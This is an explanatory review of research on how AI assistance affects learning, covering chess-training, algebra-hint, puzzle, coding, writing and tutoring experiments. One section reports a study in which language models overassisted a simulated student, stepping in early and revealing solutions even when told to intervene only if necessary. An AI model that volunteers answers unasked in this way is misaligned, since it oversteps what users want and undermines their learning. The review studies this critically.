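The psychologist Robert Bjork supplied much of the case for holding back help. In 1994 he coined the term "desirable difficulty" for effort that slows practice but improves learning in the long run. Producing an answer instead of reading it is one example, because it makes the answer easier to produce again. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties into Practice and Instruction*, warn that such methods often contradict learners' intuitions, so people who manage their own study may avoid them.

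Teachers call a similar idea "productive struggle", meaning effort on a problem that is hard but within the student's reach. Nautilus' *Mere Minutes With AI Causes a Sharp Drop in Persistence* reports that New York City barred about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade from using AI in September 2026, and that the schools chancellor argued no chatbot could replicate productive struggle.

Cognitive load theory and Bjork's theory can lead to opposite advice. For a beginner faced with (a + b)/c = d, cognitive load theory supports giving a worked example, while Bjork's theory gives a reason to have the student produce the steps. When practice goes quickly and accurately, a teacher guided by cognitive load theory would usually welcome it, but one guided by Bjork would wonder whether it had been too easy for the learning to last.

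The two theories conflict much less when the amount of help depends on the learner's level. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, adds that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has the knowledge and cues to succeed. A student who already knows how to undo a division has capacity left to work out the rest, but one who has never seen the method does not. Both theories therefore recommend showing beginners the steps and withholding more as they improve, which is consistent with the expertise reversal effect.

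*How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) partly supports this with two five-week trials involving 387 high-school physics students. The first trial required its 121 students to use the system. In that trial, low achievers improved by 0.67 standard deviations when AI gave them hints towards a solution. Middle achievers who got ordinary workbook answers did worse, by 0.54. High achievers made no significant gains, and their self-regulated learning declined. These groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

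The reconciliation is also too easy to apply after the fact, because a researcher can wait to see whether students learn before calling a difficulty desirable or undesirable. De Jong found the same problem with germane load. To make a prediction, the researcher has to measure in advance how hard a problem is for a particular student. Chess suits this well because a program can match its strength to each player and judge every move.

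### Twelve weeks in chess clubs

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani used chess to test what happens when learners control the help they get. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 club members with at least a year of training, about half of them 18 or younger. They practised at home for 12 weeks, with reminders from their coaches, a $10 payment and bonuses of up to $150.

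In Poulidis's *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, every player received an attention signal at critical positions, an alert that there was a best move to find. After the player moved, the program either confirmed the choice or revealed the best move and explained why it mattered. The researchers randomly assigned some players to a version that also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

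Pressing the button gave players a recommendation with an explanation. Players without the button also read explanations of the best moves, but only after committing to their own move. Similarly, people in the meal experiments learned from explanations given as feedback.

Players without the button improved by 64% and players with it by 30%. A gap remained in tests several weeks after training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. During training, players with the button did better at first, but the others eventually caught up.

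Use of the button grew from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* (INSEAD Knowledge). By the end, players were asking for the best move every three to four moves.

They were aware of this effect. One told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Many found that using it spoiled their sense of accomplishment, and players who had it completed 24% fewer training games. When the researchers asked what kind of tips they would want in future training, 40% of this group chose none, the most popular answer. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation, but some players may have disliked the tips.

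The researchers assigned the button at random, so the comparison is good evidence that the button reduced learning. The reason is less clear. Players may have thought less about each position, but they also played a quarter fewer games, which could by itself account for part of the gap. The loss came mostly from requests on positions that were challenging but manageable for the player, while requests on trivial or hopelessly difficult positions had little effect. The idea of productive struggle predicts this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than the main comparison because players chose when to ask for help.

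Beginners and advanced players both asked for help too often. This does not contradict the point about the learner's level, because the program adjusted its strength to each player, which kept the games challenging for everyone. Having the help button did much less harm to players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but it still did some.

Both groups learned more than club members who had not taken part. The people who signed up may have been more motivated, so the program may not have taught them more than their usual training would have. Still, it is more accurate to say that the button reduced the benefit of the training than that it made anyone worse at chess.

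### Hints that pupils asked for

An older classroom experiment favoured help on demand. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan had eighth-graders practise two algebra topics with tutoring software. On one topic, pupils clicked a button when they wanted a hint, and on the other, the program showed a hint after every error. The researchers varied the order and which method went with which topic. Among the 61 pupils who completed both, scores rose by 13.7 percentage points with hints on request and 4.1 points with automatic hints (p = 0.04). The difference was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.74.

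The study lasted one class period, pupils answered the same questions before and after practice, and they already used hint buttons regularly. Even so, its result is a reason not to conclude from the chess clubs that a program should always decide when to give help. Each algebra problem had three to five hints and only the last gave the answer, so a pupil's first click brought a clue, whereas the chess button showed the move at once. The algebra program's automatic hints interrupted pupils after errors they might have corrected alone, while the chess alerts showed players where to think. The chess players also had twelve weeks to form a habit, and the algebra pupils had one lesson.

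Pupils who often clicked through to the final answer learned less than the others under both methods. They may have been weaker to begin with, but the result also fits the idea that the content of the help matters as much as which pupils use it.

### Paying for a piece of the answer

In two experiments, people solved logic puzzles about ordering six objects. Each experiment had three phases, and people could ask for help only in the second. Asking carried a penalty, to give them a reason to think first.

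Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, let people ask for help once per puzzle. Each request lost them 0.2 points, and each solved puzzle earned them one point. The program revealed the position of one object to some of the 132 participants and the positions of three to others. Heavy users, who asked on more than 40% of the puzzles, did worse afterwards than people with similar starting scores who had never asked. The heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Light users did about as well as the non-users matched to them. The matching did not account for motivation, so people who were losing interest may have both asked more and learned less.

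The amount of help was random, so comparing people by how much they could see is fairer. People who could see the positions of three objects solved puzzles faster while they had the help, and afterwards they did not differ significantly from people who had worked alone. People who could see one position got no clear benefit at the time and ended somewhat behind those who had worked alone (p = 0.08). Three positions leave at most six possible orders to check, compared with 120 for one position, which may let a person see how the clues fit together. The bigger hint may not have suited weaker solvers. Among people who started below the median, those offered three positions finished at 2.63 correct objects per minute, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. Among stronger starters, the figures were 5.19 and 4.82. Weaker solvers also asked for help earlier and more often.

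In the later experiment, with 124 people, Wu and colleagues varied the price instead. Participants could ask for single positions as often as they liked.

| | No AI | Help at 0.18 points | Help at 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Gain, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle afterwards | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The gains were smaller when help was cheaper, but the evidence that the lower price reduced them is weak. The evidence that the lower price doubled requests for help is also weak (p < 0.10, one-sided). There is stronger evidence that the cheap-help group took longer in the last phase (p = 0.01 or less), but it was no more accurate.

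One analysis measured the share of solving time that people spent working alone before asking for help. Someone who solves a puzzle in 100 seconds has a solo share of 0.8 if they ask after 80 seconds and 0.1 if they ask after 10, though they make one request in both cases. A puzzle solved without help counts as 1. After adjusting for initial ability, people with a higher average share improved more (coefficient 0.125, 95% interval 0.002 to 0.246). The number of requests had no association with improvement (0.0004, −0.122 to 0.124). Wu and colleagues infer that improvement depends on how much independent reasoning people preserve while using AI.

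The inference is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. The two intervals overlap heavily, and the first barely excludes zero. Participants chose how long to think before asking, so those who thought longer may have been more interested in the puzzles. Everyone in the group without AI also automatically had a solo share of 1, so the estimate partly compares people with and without help.

Neither puzzle program gave a reason for the positions it revealed. Someone told that the red object goes fourth has one fewer position to work out but learns nothing about how to use the clues. The experiments are therefore better evidence about partial answers than about explained recommendations, which at least give people something to study.

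### Helpers that step in too soon

A chat assistant can volunteer the next step without being asked, and how much its user gets to work out then depends on how much the assistant holds back. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having language models watch a simulated student, itself a smaller language model, reason through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The watching model saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could either wait or send the student its only message.

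The four models intervened on 90% of the problems, on average after seeing 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have got right alone. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary did not change the overall pattern.

When the researchers showed the models the student's whole attempt and whether its answer was correct, the models stepped in on 54% of problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. The models could evidently leave a successful student alone, but they rarely waited to find out whether the student would succeed.

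Fifty people recruited online took the same role for 30 of the brain teasers. Half of the people saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models did in the comparison below.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning seen before stepping in | 74% | 24% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that nearly gave it | 30% | 45% |

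People more often told the student only that a path was wrong, or confirmed that the reasoning was sound, which the models never did. These people were not teachers, and brain teasers are an unusual subject, so the comparison does not show how a good tutor behaves. Models newer than these four may hold back more.

The messages turned 25.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 5.4% from right to wrong, but they did not reliably help the student with new problems that required the same skill. The study is much more informative about the helpers than about human learning. The simulated student never gets bored, discouraged or lazy, and it "learned" only in the sense of having the earlier problem in front of it, so its results on new problems are poor evidence of how people learn.

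### Who decides when to help

If people ask too often and assistants volunteer too much, a designer could have the program ration help according to the learner's needs, as Poulidis recommends. The objection is that this takes the decision away from the learner. A player may care more about winning tonight's game than about improving, and is entitled to. The player may also know something the program cannot detect, such as whether they moved slowly because they were thinking hard or because they lacked knowledge. Finally, knowing when to ask for help is a skill, and someone who never makes that choice doesn't practice it.

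Learners often use that freedom badly, both when they ask for help and when they don't. Razzaq and Heffernan cite earlier research in which unproductive help-seeking made up 72% of students' actions, and another study in which students often didn't ask for help after several errors. But evidence of bad choices is not enough to answer the objection, because people are entitled to make bad choices.

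The stronger reply appeals to the learners' own goals. The chess players wanted to improve and believed the button was hindering them, yet they pressed it more each week. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, give an economic model of this kind of conflict, in which a researcher chooses between a quick project and a slower one with a larger payoff. An extra option ordinarily can't make a person worse off, because they can ignore it, but a tempting option can if resisting it takes effort.

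Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of unaided practice is worth 10 to a player, an hour with the button is worth 5, and resisting the button subtracts 3. The player resists and gets 7, but would have got 10 if the button had not been there. In some versions of the choice, AI increases the skill that people acquire, so the model does not imply that AI always harms learning.

This reply supports removing the button for a player who asks for that, perhaps through a setting the player locks before the game starts. It gives much less support for removing the button when a player objects, and 60% of the players with the button did not choose training without tips. The question is different for children, because adults already decide much of how they study.

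Designers can also delay or limit help without refusing it altogether. Hamsa Bastani suggests a limit on requests per session, or a 30-second wait like the one in the cognitive-forcing experiment.

*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that coaches people to seek targeted help while they solve problems. Its users valued getting unstuck without being given the solution, and several expected to use AI more wisely as a result. However, their answers to questionnaires about planning their own learning, sustaining effort and seeking help changed no more than those of a comparison group.

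## Chat assistants that can do the whole task

The chess button revealed one move at a time, whereas a general chat assistant can write a whole essay or program and explain any line on request. This is the hardest test of the fifth premise, because the finished work is as easy to get as the explanation. Researchers have given people such assistants, then tested what they could do without them. Some groups did worse than people who had never had the assistant, and others did better.

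### Mathematics practice with two chatbots

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The practice sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary published by Stanford. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT with the GPT-4 model. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group used textbooks and other traditional resources, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. All the students then took an exam without AI.

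| | Grades in practice, against the control group | Grades on the unaided exam, against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative to the control group's grades, not points on the exam. If the 17% loss applied evenly, a student who would have scored 60 after practising with the textbook would score about 50 after practising with GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. In PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, co-author Alp Sungu said the harm was a surprise.

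GPT Tutor prevented the loss but did not improve exam results. Students more than doubled their practice grades with it, then did about as well on the exam as students who had practised with the textbook. Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor had the teachers' input and was instructed to hold back answers, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences protected the students.

### Developers learning a new library

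Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that lets a program do other things while it waits for a task to finish. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using written instructions and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on how Trio works, what a piece of code does and what is wrong with faulty code.

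The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is large either way (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01). The assistant saved about two minutes on average, which was not a significant difference.

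The gap was widest on questions about faulty code. The median developer without the assistant ran into three errors while programming, and the median developer with it ran into one. Some errors came from misusing Trio's own features, so fixing them required learning how the library works. Shen and Tamkin think this is largely why the control group learned more.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers who had the assistant by how they used it.

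| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
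| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69% and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. The top group did about as well as developers without an assistant, so these ways of using it preserved learning but did not clearly add to it. The 86% comes from only two people. Developers also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Anthropic's account states that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

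Of the 25 developers who had the assistant and whose recordings survived, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and requests for explanations outnumbered requests for code by 79 to 51. The group still learned less on average, so asking for an occasional explanation did not make up for having the assistant write or repair the code. Developers who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, as the ICAP scale would predict, since copying adds nothing of the learner's own.

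### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Liu and colleagues gave people a GPT-5 assistant preloaded with each problem and its solution, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. In both fraction experiments, people who had used the assistant solved fewer of these three problems than the control group. A third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admission test. After five practice questions, people given the assistant answered 76% of the final three correctly, compared with 89% for those who worked alone (p = 0.007).

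Liu and colleagues also tested whether people gave up more easily. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the final problems they skipped.

| Experiment | Had the assistant | Worked alone | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 20% | 11% | 0.031 |
| Fractions, with unaided screening test | 10% | 7% | 0.239 |
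| Reading comprehension | 8% | 1% | 0.008 |

The evidence that the assistant reduced persistence is weaker than the evidence that it reduced scores. The first result was affected by uneven exclusions, and the difference was not significant once the researchers fixed that problem. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of effort. Liu and colleagues treat it as independent of ability, but a person who has practised less may skip a problem because they can't solve it.

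After the second fractions experiment, people reported how they had used the assistant.

| | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

The random comparison between everyone who had the assistant (71%) and everyone who did not (77%) is a better estimate of the harm than a comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it practised in much the same way as the control group but solved 12 percentage points more, so they must have differed from the average participant in some way that the screening test of three easy problems did not detect. People who asked for answers may have differed in the other direction.

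Online experiments of this kind also depend on the control group working alone. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the control participants used AI despite instructions not to, so the researchers moved to another platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use AI, but any who did anyway could have distorted the results in either direction.

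### Learning from a finished letter

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found that practising with AI helped learning rather than harming it. In their main experiment, 2,238 people rewrote a badly written job-application letter and took a short lesson on five principles of clear professional writing, such as "less is more". The researchers then randomly assigned them to rewrite another letter with an AI tool, to do so without it, or to skip the practice. The tool immediately produced an improved version of a letter. Finally, everyone rewrote a new letter alone.

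People who had practised with the tool wrote better letters than people who had practised without it, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.41 in a second unaided test a day later, which 87% of participants took. They had also worked less during practice, typing about a quarter as many keystrokes. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising without AI would teach more.

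A further experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the tool with two stronger alternatives. One group received personal feedback from professional editors with an average of 25 years' experience, and another could search Google for examples and tips. People with the AI tool improved more than either group. In the last experiment, some people only saw an AI-written letter and did not practise. They improved as much as people who had practised with the tool, and the benefit was still there the next day.

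This suggests that people learned from the example rather than from operating the tool. The letter served much the same purpose as a worked example in algebra. Participants had just read the principles, and the improved letter showed those principles in use, with long sentences cut and the applicant's strengths set out in a list. A reader can see most of what makes such a letter good by looking at it, but can't tell from the answer 17/24 how to solve a fraction problem. People are therefore more likely to learn from a finished answer when its good features are visible and they already know what to look for.

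The experiments may make the benefit look larger than it would be elsewhere, for two reasons. The unaided tests repeated the practised task, so people could do well by copying the look of the example, and nobody tested them on other kinds of writing, such as a report or a complaint. GPT-4o also graded the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human assistants (r = 0.70), but the advantage was modest when ordinary readers chose which of two letters was more likely to win an interview. They chose letters by people who had practised with AI 54% of the time, compared with 50% for letters by people who had practised alone.

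The result also depends on how little the control group learned. People who practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised, probably because they got no feedback on their letters. The comparisons with editors and Google are therefore more impressive.

### Two trials with university students

In two trials, economists tested chat assistants with students who were studying for a test rather than practising a skill. IZA, a network of labour economists, published both as discussion papers.

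*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 students in Berlin had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. Some had a GPT-4 tutor from the start, some got it after ten minutes of reading alone, and the rest had only the text. The tutor answered questions using the course material. All the students then took a 25-question test without the text or the tutor, and earned money for each right answer.

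Students with a tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that making students read first would work better. Instead, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 above the control group, while those who had to wait scored 0.13 above it, a gain that was not significant. The paper's summary calls the difference between the two tutor groups significant, but it is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066). Even so, the trial does not support making students wait. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as the tutor appeared, whereas the others used it gradually as they read.

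Students who knew less at the start and those who said they procrastinated less gained the most. The second finding fits the chess experiment, where access to easy help created a self-control problem.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* includes its own trial as well as the survey of other trials. Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, economists at Middlebury College, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about two-thirds of them did. The other half could use Google and Wikipedia.

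Students took a short test immediately and a longer, unannounced one a week later. Allowing students to use ChatGPT raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on the immediate test (0.28 standard deviations) and by 3.9 points a week later (0.21, p = 0.068). The immediate gain may be inflated, because students in the ChatGPT group broke that test's rules more often. Excluding students who admitted breaking them reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the later test, so its result is probably the better guide, although it is less certain.

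A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and classified the users. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

| What users had ChatGPT do | Share of users | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help them understand | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
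| Both | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Do the work | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work submitted by far the best essays but had lost that advantage a week later. This pattern is expected, but the bottom row describes only about six people, and none of the differences a week later is significant at the 5% level. The classification is also unstable, since the July 2026 version of the paper classified 49% of users as working with the AI and 32% as having it do the work.

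### Four weeks of judging news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* reports a longer study, on how people judge news. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab recruited 105 people online, and 67 completed all three sessions over four weeks without failing the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

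Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. By the fourth week, accuracy on the new items people judged afterwards had fallen 15.3 points, almost entirely because they were failing to spot fakes. Accuracy at the start of the session, before any help, had fallen 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Yet 18 of the 67 participants went from doubting the chatbot to crediting it with teaching them.

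The study had no group without AI, as the researchers acknowledge, so it cannot rule out tiredness as the cause of the fall.

People could also learn little from the chatbot's method, because it relied on searching the web for each headline. In the researchers' own trials, it got fewer than half of the items right without the search.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, an account for general readers, reports that people tended to do worse later when the chatbot gave away the answer immediately. The paper's evidence for this is indirect, because giving the answer at the start was correlated with lower accuracy on fake items that people judged *before* the conversation (r = −0.31). The chatbot may simply have been more direct with people who were getting things wrong.

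Guiding questions look more promising. They were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy on fake items that people judged alone afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). But the researchers tested 21 kinds of conversational move, so one or two would probably reach significance by chance.

### What separates harm from benefit

An assistant reduces learning only if it replaces something that would have taught more. The results are easier to reconcile when we consider what the people without AI were doing.

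| Who was learning | What people without AI did | Effect of AI on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students with GPT Base | Practised from textbooks | 17% lower grades |
| Software developers | Wrote code and fixed their own errors | −0.74 standard deviations |
| Adults solving fractions (screened) | Solved problems and saw the solution after a mistake | −0.19 |
| Letter writers | Rewrote a letter alone | +0.38 |
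| Economics students | Read a textbook, without taking notes | +0.23 |
| Students writing essays | Read, searched and wrote | +0.28 at once, +0.21 after a week |

The developers and the people solving fractions had good ways to learn alone, because the computer or the screen showed them when they were wrong, while the letter writers had none. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways.

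Whether the student or the AI produces the answer matters most when the test measures the ability to produce it. GPT Base could solve the problems that students would later have to solve alone. The tutor in Berlin had no such answer to give, because the students' only task was to understand a text. The letter experiments are the exception. The AI wrote the whole letter, but people still improved because they could learn from it how to write another.

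It is harder to tell whether asking why helps, because people who ask may be better learners anyway. Experiments that randomly assign how people use an assistant avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. In four of them, steering people towards working things out raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods included a fixed sequence of prompts and a requirement to take notes. In another, written advice led students to paste in whole questions less often but did not raise their exam scores. Encouraging people to ask why can therefore help, but changing what they type is not enough on its own.

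The match between practice and test also affects the result. People who practised letters took a test on letters. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz and asked about concepts and errors, which the control group had to deal with but the people who delegated their code did not. A test of whether developers could produce another working program with an assistant might have shown no loss. The right test depends on what people will need to do, and someone who has to check an assistant's code must be able to find its errors.

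Time may also explain part of the disagreement. Both IZA trials fixed students' time, so they gained little by finishing early. Middlebury students with ChatGPT spent about as long as the others but moved some of their time from writing to reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin told their developers to work as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues' participants had no reason to spend extra time. Outside a laboratory, many people use an assistant to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that the gains they found may not carry over to students who use AI this way, and cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest.

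### Small samples, short delays and older assistants

Comparisons with large samples rarely include detailed accounts of how people used AI. Lira and colleagues had thousands of participants, and Bastani and colleagues nearly 1,000, but the analyses of individual patterns of use rely on groups as small as two people. These analyses are useful for suggesting experiments, but they are a poor basis for ranking ways of using a chatbot.

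Most of the unaided tests also took place within minutes of the task. The longest delay in a randomized comparison was a week, at Middlebury, and by then the effect was smaller and less certain than at first. Anthropic notes that its quiz cannot show whether the loss would matter months later, when the developers had used Trio more.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a much longer period, the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It analyses millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, comparing problems that AI can solve more or less easily and work done under more or less supervision. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained. Nobody assigned students to use AI, so this conclusion depends on whether the comparison rules out other changes over those years. The result agrees with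 the Turkish experiment, which makes it unlikely that the harm found there was only a novelty effect.

The assistants in these studies were mostly versions of GPT-4, and only Liu and colleagues used GPT-5. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in effect between model versions or between shorter and longer studies. It suggests that the tasks rarely needed more than the earlier models could do. In most of the experiments here, too, the assistant could already give a right answer on request. Better models would change the range of work people can hand over more than they would change these results.

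A change in how people use assistants may matter more for learning than a rise in accuracy. Developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had to put their questions into words, and some spent up to six minutes on a single question, rereading the instructions as they wrote. The researchers think this effort may have taught the developers something. Coding agents, which write and run code with little human input, remove much of that effort. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, though they did not test one.

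## When a decision aid should teach

A decision aid that teaches is usually harder to use than one that only supplies answers. The user may take longer, make more mistakes while learning and enjoy the work less. Whether the skill is worth these drawbacks depends on how often the user will need it and who suffers from the mistakes.

### Reasons to want people to learn

Users have an obvious reason to keep their own skills when an AI is often wrong. But many AI systems already do better than their users, and the next version is usually better, so a lasting case for learning must also apply when the AI is excellent.

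Even an excellent AI can become unavailable if its supplier withdraws it or a network fails. In their paper on the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues cite research on people who had relied for years on software for managing fixed assets. Losing the software revealed that their accounting skills had declined.

Someone may also have to check the AI's advice and answer for the result. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulations and ethical principles often leave the final decision to a doctor or a judge even when an algorithm is more accurate. A judge who cannot assess the advice can only pass it on. Human judgement still matters because a good decision also depends on facts and wishes that the system may not have. For example, an aid may be right that pilates suits Natalie's goals but not know that she has tried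 it and hated it. Someone who understands why it recommended pilates can pick a sensible substitute.

People also value competence for its own sake. Psychologists who study motivation at work treat it as a basic need, alongside autonomy and connection to others. Chess players still study openings even though programs have beaten the best humans for decades. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) gives racing and rehabilitation as examples of activities where human skill is the goal.

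A better AI may make the loss of skill more likely. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation, and who delegates more when AI-assisted work appears to go better than unaided work. In the model, two people who start with slightly different skills can end up with very different ones. Raising the AI's capability widens the range of starting points from which people slide towards low skill, and it makes delegation look beneficial for longer. This result comes from mathematics, not from observing real workers, but it is a reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as AI improves.

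### Reasons to leave the user alone

If a task is rare, the skill may fade before the person needs it again. A person who compares mortgages twice in a lifetime has little to gain from becoming good at it. If a decision is urgent, any harm from using it to teach falls on the person affected. Noti and colleagues accept that in an emergency it may be best to work with the doctor's current abilities, even if the doctor could learn. More generally, the patients who may get worse care while a doctor learns are often not the ones who benefit later.

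When the AI is far better than its user, learning may also make little difference to decisions. In the exercise experiment, the AI was right 71% of the time. The best-taught group was right 47% of the time without it, so anyone with access to the AI would still have been wise to use it.

People can still learn from a program much stronger than they are. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach four chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program much stronger than any human. Their scores on puzzles about those concepts rose by 6 to 42 percentage points, although the puzzles varied in difficulty and the sample was very small. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that professional Go players did not change their strategy after seeing the moves of AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player. They began to make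 better decisions only after open-source programs let them see the reasoning behind such moves. This is encouraging for explanations, but professional players have unusually strong reasons to study them.

An employer can also train people separately from live decisions. A bank could have its loan officers practise on old applications where it knows whether the borrower repaid, which would give them the feedback that new applications lack. The case for teaching through the decision aid is strongest when such training is too expensive or doesn't happen.

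Learning does not always reduce safety, either. *Proximal State Nudging* reports two experiments, with a total of 60 learners, on parallel parking and racing in a driving simulator. The system shares control of the car and guides learners towards the situations from which they can learn most. In the best case, their unaided driving improved seven times as much as with ordinary shared control, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The result suggests that well-chosen help can be safer than practice alone and better for learning than ordinary help.

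### A break-even calculation

The exercise experiment has the figures for a rough estimate of what learning costs. Contrasting the recommendation with a predicted human answer left people slightly less accurate with the AI than ordinary explanations did (0.56 against 0.58) and more accurate alone afterwards (0.47 against 0.39). Over the 14 assisted decisions, the contrast therefore cost

14 × (0.58 − 0.56) = 0.28 correct answers

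and each later unaided decision returned 0.47 − 0.39 = 0.08 of a correct answer. The cost is repaid after

0.28 / 0.08 = 3.5 unaided decisions

so the people who saw the contrast come out ahead on the fourth.

The accuracy difference was not statistically significant, so the true loss may be zero or several times larger than the estimate. How long the gain lasts is also unknown, because the final test came straight after the assisted decisions. Suppose a quarter of the remaining gain fades between one unaided decision and the next. The gains are then 0.08, 0.06, 0.045 and so on, and together they make up for the lost accuracy only on the eighth decision. If a third fades each time, the gains never total more than 0.24, which is too little to make up for the loss.

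The calculation counts only decisions that people make without the AI. If the AI is unavailable for one decision in 50, a person has to make 175 decisions to reach 3.5 unaided ones. A busy loan officer makes that many in a few days, but someone choosing their own mortgage won't in a lifetime. A user who has learned might also catch more of the AI's errors, so teaching would break even sooner, but the experiment found no sign of that. The calculation also leaves out the time people spent and treats every correct answer as equally valuable.

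### Advice that teaches its user

Noti and colleagues study the same trade-off in a mathematical model. An algorithm selects which information a person sees, and the person makes the prediction. Weather apps, for example, display humidity, which most people can interpret, instead of the dew point, which is a better guide to discomfort.

In the main example, a doctor can use three tests to estimate a patient's risk. Each test has a true weight, a, which is how much its result should change the estimate. The doctor's belief about that weight is h.

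| | True weight (a) | Doctor's belief (h) |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Test 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Test 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

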